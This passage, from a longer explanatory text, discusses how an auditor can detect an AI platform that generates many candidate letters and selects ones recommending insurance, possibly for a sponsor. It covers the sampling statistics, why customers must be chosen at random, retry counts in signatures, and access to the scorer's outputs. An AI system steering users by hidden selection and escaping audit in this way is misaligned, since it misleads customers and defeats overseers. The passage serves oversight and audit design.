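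Even a complete match is weak evidence when there is only one letter. If 4 of the 16 candidates recommend the insurance, a platform that picked at random would send such a letter a quarter of the time. A platform might also request several answers only to have a spare if one fails.

More letters provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the auditor obtains letters from five different customers and all five recommend the insurance. If the share in the logs is 4 in 16 each time, random choice would produce this result only about once in 1,000 cases. The auditor has to choose the customers at random. Letters from people who complained would be misleading, because customers who received no recommendation had no reason to complain.

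Providers could make selection easier to spot by including in each signature the number of answers they have already returned to the same prompt. None of the schemes described here does this. A high number would give the auditor a reason to ask for the other answers, though honest retries would raise it too.

An auditor can't tell from the logs what the scorer rewarded, so they would also need the scorer and the scores it gave the candidates. A sponsor might have paid for the preference, or the scorer might have learned it from old letters that happened to mention insurance.
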